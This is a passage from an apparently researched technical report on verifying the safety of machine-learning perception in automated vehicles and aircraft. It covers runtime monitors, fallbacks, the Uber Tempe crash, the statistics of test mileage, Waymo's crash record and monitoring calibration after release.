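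They then added blur, fog, noise and excessive brightness to the images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected every image, so it caught all the errors, while the monitor for model errors caught only 6% of them. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, but the monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught only 16% of these errors, presumably because the blur hardly changed the four properties it measures. Because coverage varies this much with the type of fault, a single coverage figure means little without the mix of faults behind it.

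In moderate fog, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected 79% of the images, although the network was right on 74%. Dario and colleagues find a high rejection rate acceptable in such conditions because the conditions are rare. But fog can cover an airport for hours, and every aircraft that arrives in that time might lose the system.

### After a rejection

Both remaining rates rest on the assumption that the system has a safe alternative when it rejects an output. Henne and colleagues describe a "safety envelope" that monitors the network, isolates it after a fault and switches to a separately verified fallback. *A Framework to Handle Uncertainties of Machine Learning Models* (Vasudevan, Abdullatif and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that can switch between the automated system, the driver and a fail-safe control, and that gives the driver a set time to take over.

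The time a driver needs to take over limits what a handover can achieve. At 108 km/h, a car covers 300 metres in ten seconds, so handing over to a driver who needs ten seconds will not help a pedestrian 60 metres ahead. A handover is better suited to problems that build up slowly, such as thickening fog.

Slowing down early is often the least disruptive response. With firm braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 metres from 30 km/h, not counting the distance it travels before the brakes respond. The lower speed also gives the detector more images of the scene before the car reaches it.

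US policy uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car should reach after a failure. Arizona's 2018 rules, as quoted in an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, give a complete stop as an example. Stopping at the kerb of a quiet street may well be safe, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway, in a tunnel or on a level crossing may cause an accident.

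A car can also switch to a simpler channel, such as a radar that brakes for any large object ahead. This works only if whatever confused the camera has not also confused the radar. The simpler channel will usually do less than the network, so the car may also have to drive more slowly while it relies on the radar.

An aircraft on approach can't stop, but its pilots can go around, which means climbing away and trying again. They need enough fuel for this, and if fog triggered the monitor, it may do so again on the next approach. After touchdown, there may not be enough runway left to take off again. A monitor on a system that steers the aircraft along the runway therefore needs a different fallback from a monitor on a system that guides the descent.

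Every fallback adds some risk, which the calculation should include. In the earlier example, the monitor left 10 missed pedestrians per million encounters, of whom the car would hit about one. It also rejected about 51,000 outputs. If one fallback in 10,000 caused a collision, perhaps because the following driver could not stop in time, the rejections would cause about five collisions. That is more than the remaining misses would cause, even though the monitor would have met the error budget for missed pedestrians.

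### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her. According to the NTSB, it never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
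|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

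Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore could not tell that the object had been moving steadily across the road, and predicted that it would stay where it was or follow the lane. The car continued at about 44 mph. The NTSB's account gives no confidence scores, but a monitor could have detected the problem without them. A system that changes an object's class several times in three seconds has not identified it, so the monitor could have treated the changes themselves as a fault.

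The car still had time to stop when the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It was then about 50 metres away, and would have needed about 42 metres to stop under the software's own limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

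The operator was therefore the main fallback. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking could have served as a simpler channel, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

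After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and gradually removed the one-second delay. In a simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, so the delay may have been unnecessary, although better classification may also have reduced false alarms.

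## What testing can show before and after release

In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of the software braked in time. That result covers one pedestrian on one road. To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is within the permitted hourly rate, a maker needs many hours of driving without a failure. The number of hours is about 3 divided by the permitted rate, using the formula from the phantom-braking example.

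| Limit | Hours without an event | Time with 100 vehicles running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ incidents per hour (Li's figure for cars) | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| $10^{-5}$ per flight hour (major failure condition) | 300,000 | 4 months |
| $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour (EU footnote) | 30 million | 34 years |
| $10^{-9}$ per flight hour (catastrophic failure condition) | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

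Cars already sold could reach the third figure quickly, since 75,000 of them driven for 400 hours each would cover 30 million hours in a year. But their passengers and everyone around them would bear the risk that the test was supposed to rule out.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, makes a similar calculation in miles. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at 25 mph, day and night. Any death would raise the required mileage. To measure a death rate of about that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths, which would take the same 100 cars 400 years.

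These distances depend on the benchmark and the confidence level. The death rate includes motorcycles, and leaving them out would lower the rate and lengthen the test. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need only about 4 million miles without one. At a 50% confidence level, which Kalra and Paddock note the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

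Aviation's limits are even harder to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They assumed that every input has the same chance of causing a failure, and noted that testing gets harder if the chance varies.

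Their formula allows one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and whose inputs engineers can test quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the million years become 16 months. Butler and Finelli saw no use for this in flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second. But the pedestrian detector looks more like the slow system if each encounter counts as one input. The earlier budget of one miss in 100,000 requires 300,000 encounters without a miss, or 3 million hours on the road. A simulator that ran each encounter in two seconds would finish in a week, so it matters a great deal how realistic the simulated encounters are.

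### Why an update reopens the question

Test teams usually fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli tried to predict a program's final failure rate from the trend over successive fixes, using data from an experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the flight computer's target, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

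Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it helps less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Such predictions also assume that the fixes work. A bad fix can make a program much worse, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the new version for a long time. Retraining a neural network can also introduce new errors, so a strict statistician would restart the count at zero after each update.

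Starting from zero gives very weak predictions. If an observer has no prior knowledge of a program and it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours as

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of surviving a million.

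A maker might point to its record with earlier updates as evidence that the next one will be safe. If all $n$ earlier updates met the safety target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten good updates, that is 92%, so there is still an 8% chance of releasing a car that misses the target. The formula also treats the updates as comparable, though one might correct a map while another replaces the detector.

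IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 is based, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### Ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving. Two of them, splitting the accepted rate of harm into factors and using redundant sensors, came up earlier. A third is to accept a lower confidence level. ISO 21448 sets no minimum, and by their account its example uses 67%. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 67% cuts the required test distance by almost two thirds, but the resulting evidence is weaker.

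Another option is to split the hazardous behaviour into two steps and test each separately. Phantom braking begins when the software wrongly predicts a collision, and only some of these predictions lead to braking. Suppose at most one in 100 does. The earlier limit of one phantom braking per 200,000 kilometres then allows one false prediction per 2,000 kilometres, which a team can check fairly quickly. But the team also has to prove the "one in 100" figure. If it divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally between the two estimates, it needs about 370 false predictions without any braking. At one per 2,000 kilometres, collecting them takes about 740,000 kilometres, more than the 600,000 of the direct test. The method saves driving only if recordings from an older car can supply those cases, and the maker then has to show that the new car makes the same kinds of false prediction.

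Sequential tests let the team check the result during the test. Suppose the test compares the permitted rate of phantom braking with a quarter of that rate, with a 5% risk of passing a car at the limit and a 20% risk of failing one at the lower rate. The car passes after about 740,000 kilometres without an event, and each event adds about 370,000 kilometres to the distance required. The car fails if a second event occurs within the first 320,000 kilometres. A good car that has one event therefore doesn't have to start again, but a car with no events has to drive further than in the direct test.

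Bayesian tests start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believes about the failure rate before the test. With a flat prior, which treats all rates alike, the required distance is still 600,000 kilometres. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the distance to about 384,000 kilometres. Changing the prior adds no information about the car, so Betschinske and colleagues are right that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test. They recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

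Extreme-value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses. Engineers record how close the car came to a collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to zero distance. Åsljung and colleagues used this method to estimate rates that agreed with traffic statistics, with much less driving than a direct test would take. The result depends heavily on the measure of closeness. The method also seems poorly suited to a detector that completely misses pedestrians in one kind of coat, because near misses with pedestrians the car detected a little late contain no information about pedestrians it never detects.

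A team can also test on difficult routes and weight the results to match normal driving. If it drives half its distance at night instead of the usual tenth, it counts each night-time event as 0.2 events and each daytime event as 1.8. Betschinske and colleagues found no published case where anyone had used this method to justify a shorter road test. A real route differs from normal driving in many ways at once, so the right weights are hard to determine.

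### Simulation and scenario tests

The cheapest kind of simulation, and a common one, replays old recordings through new software. It stops being valid if the maker changes or moves a camera, because the camera would now record something different. A replay also can't show what happens after the new software makes a different decision, because any pedestrian in the recording is reacting to what the car did under the old software.

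Scenario tests build each situation from parameters, such as the pedestrian's speed and distance. Engineers estimate how often a scenario occurs and multiply that by the share of simulated runs that end in a collision. If a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 0.02 times an hour and the simulated car hits one in 100,000 of them, this scenario contributes $2 \times 10^{-7}$ collisions per hour. The total leaves out any scenario that nobody listed, however dangerous. Engineers also have to assume that the car behaves similarly between the values they test, for example that a car that stops for pedestrians at 20 and 30 metres also stops at 25. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this does not always hold, and they found no accepted figure for how many scenarios are enough.

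They conclude that all ten methods have gaps or other serious weaknesses, and that nothing can yet fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that their ratings of the individual methods are subjective.

In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported the release of ISO/PAS 34506, an international standard for judging whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy. The assessment covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. Makers can submit the result as evidence under UN Regulation No. 185, but they still have to meet the regulation's own requirements.

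A simulator that reproduces braking distances accurately may still draw pedestrians with slightly wrong textures, and the detector's confidence on those images may differ from its confidence on images of real pedestrians. A team that wants to use simulated images to check calibration therefore has to first compare the detector's scores on them with its scores on matching real images.

### Starting from a cautious belief

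Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a feasible test can support a claim of a very low failure rate only if there were already strong grounds to believe it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such grounds without overstating them. The engineer states one belief rather than a complete prior, which nobody could justify in detail, and the method assumes the worst case for everything else.

Suppose design reviews and earlier tests have made a carmaker 90% sure that its car causes at most $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour. The limit is $10^{-7}$. In the worst case that fits this belief, the rate is exactly $10^{-8}$ with a probability of 90% and just above $10^{-7}$ with a probability of 10%. A car just over the limit has the best chance of any unacceptable car of getting through the test. After $t$ hours without a death, the probability that the car meets the limit is then at least

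$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-10^{-8}t}}{0.9\,e^{-10^{-8}t} + 0.1\,e^{-10^{-7}t}}$$

This reaches 95% after 8.3 million hours, compared with 30 million for the direct test, although this 95% is the probability that the car is acceptable, while the direct test's 95% describes the strength of the test. If the maker starts only 50% sure, it needs 33 million hours, so the saving comes entirely from the initial belief. A regulator would have to ask what justifies the 90%, and ask again after each major update.

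### What Waymo's fleet has shown

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate numbers, some calculated from the published reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
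| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Crashes with any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crashes with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Front-to-rear crashes with an injury | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Although there were only three serious crashes, a 95% interval for the underlying number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which still puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. In a separate study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

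Front-to-rear crashes improved least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Phantom braking would cause crashes of this kind, but the totals include crashes that were the other driver's fault, so they don't show how often a Waymo braked without reason.

It is still unclear how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers, and its tables don't list deaths separately. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if a fleet had no deaths over that distance, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is no better than the human average. At 25 mph, the distance would take about 11 million hours, roughly a third of the time needed to show that a fleet meets the EU's indicative limit.

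The human benchmark also has limits. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 90% lower than the human rate in the San Francisco comparison (0.67 against 6.71 per million miles) but 65% lower in Los Angeles (0.86 against 2.49), mostly because the human rates differ. Like the national averages discussed earlier, the benchmark includes drunk drivers, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo drives as well as the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities have little snow.

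It also excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and in a separate incident one had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, but the regulator said the cars kept entering construction zones afterwards. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

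The crash statistics are consistent with the ban, because a fleet can have an excellent average safety record on city streets and still have a repeated fault on another type of road. Three cars entering the same closure suggests a shared weakness more than three separate accidents. The failed correction also illustrates the 1993 warning about fixes.

Sataua quotes the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who cautions that Waymo's cars and software may have changed since they drove many of those miles. This matters more for comparing deaths than serious injuries. The total had passed 220 million miles in March, according to Quartz (2026), so the fleet now covers about 50 million miles in three months. Over that distance, human drivers would average about ten crashes with a serious injury, enough to reveal a large difference for a version that stays in service for three months. They would average only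 about 0.5 deaths, too few for such a comparison.

### From crash records to calibration

None of these figures measures the calibration of the models inside the car. Suppose a camera detector reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 99% of the time. If lidar and radar catch almost all its errors, the fleet's crash record will look the same as with a calibrated detector. A car with a perfectly calibrated detector can also still crash if the planner brakes too late. A good record shows that any miscalibration has rarely led to injuries on these streets with these other safeguards. It can't be used to justify putting the same detector in a car without lidar.

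It is also unclear whether the cars in the freeway incidents failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and chose a bad path. Better calibration might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

### Doubt about the safety argument

Because no single test is sufficient, makers combine their evidence in a safety case. Waymo applies approval guidelines to decide whether each software version is ready, and uses its safety case to show that this process is sound. It treats the crash statistics as a check after release, not as proof that a new version is safe enough. In its collision-avoidance tests, it compares the software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's public account of this process includes no required level of calibration or model confidence.

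Adding more evidence may raise confidence less than one would expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a product that has passed a long test without failures and was built using a development process that has worked before. It deserves more trust than a product with only one of these advantages, but not dramatically more, because a few earlier successes justify only modest initial confidence.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a method that separates the argument that the car is safe from the argument that the first argument deserves trust. The second part examines three kinds of assertion. For a claim that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000, they might be:

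- Context: the test routes represent the places where customers will drive.
- Evidence: the 300,000 encounters were independent and the labels were correct.
- Inference: a low miss rate per encounter really does lead to few collisions per hour.

For each claim, the maker has to give reasons to believe it, identify the remaining doubts and explain why they are small enough to accept.

The paper also ranks uncertainties by how measurable they are. At the lower levels, results vary by chance, and a confidence interval shows by how much. Above that, the evidence may be incomplete, for instance because nobody tested in winter. At the highest level, engineers may not understand how the system and its surroundings interact, and can only rank their knowledge by judgement. The paper therefore calls for both numerical evidence and qualitative argument, and for makers to keep refining the argument after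 release.

### Monitoring calibration after release

To check calibration in use, a maker has to record the model's confidence and later find out whether the output was right. Software can often do this with images the car records as it gets closer. A shape that the detector scored at 0.6 from 80 metres is usually unmistakable at 15 metres, so the later image can be used to label the earlier one. To find pedestrians the car never detected, the maker needs another sensor or people to review randomly chosen recordings. Reviewing only the drives in which something went wrong would make the detector look worse than it is.

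The check then compares expected errors with actual ones. Among 10,000 independent detections with 99% confidence, about 100 should be wrong, and chance would rarely push the number above 130. If the maker counts 140, the calibration has probably drifted. At 99.99% confidence, the maker should find only one error in 10,000 detections. If the true error rate has doubled, it should find two, which could easily be chance. A reasonably clear warning would take about 100,000 detections, where the doubled rate would produce 20 errors instead of 10.

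The maker should run this check separately for each software version, city and type of weather, but more groups mean more false alarms. With 200 groups and a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about ten groups will look wrong every week even if nothing has changed. A stricter test reduces the false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem.

When a warning turns out to be real, the maker can withdraw the car from the affected conditions or fit a new calibration temperature. The second option is a software update that changes which boxes pass the braking threshold, so the maker has to measure missed pedestrians and phantom braking again before sending it to the fleet.
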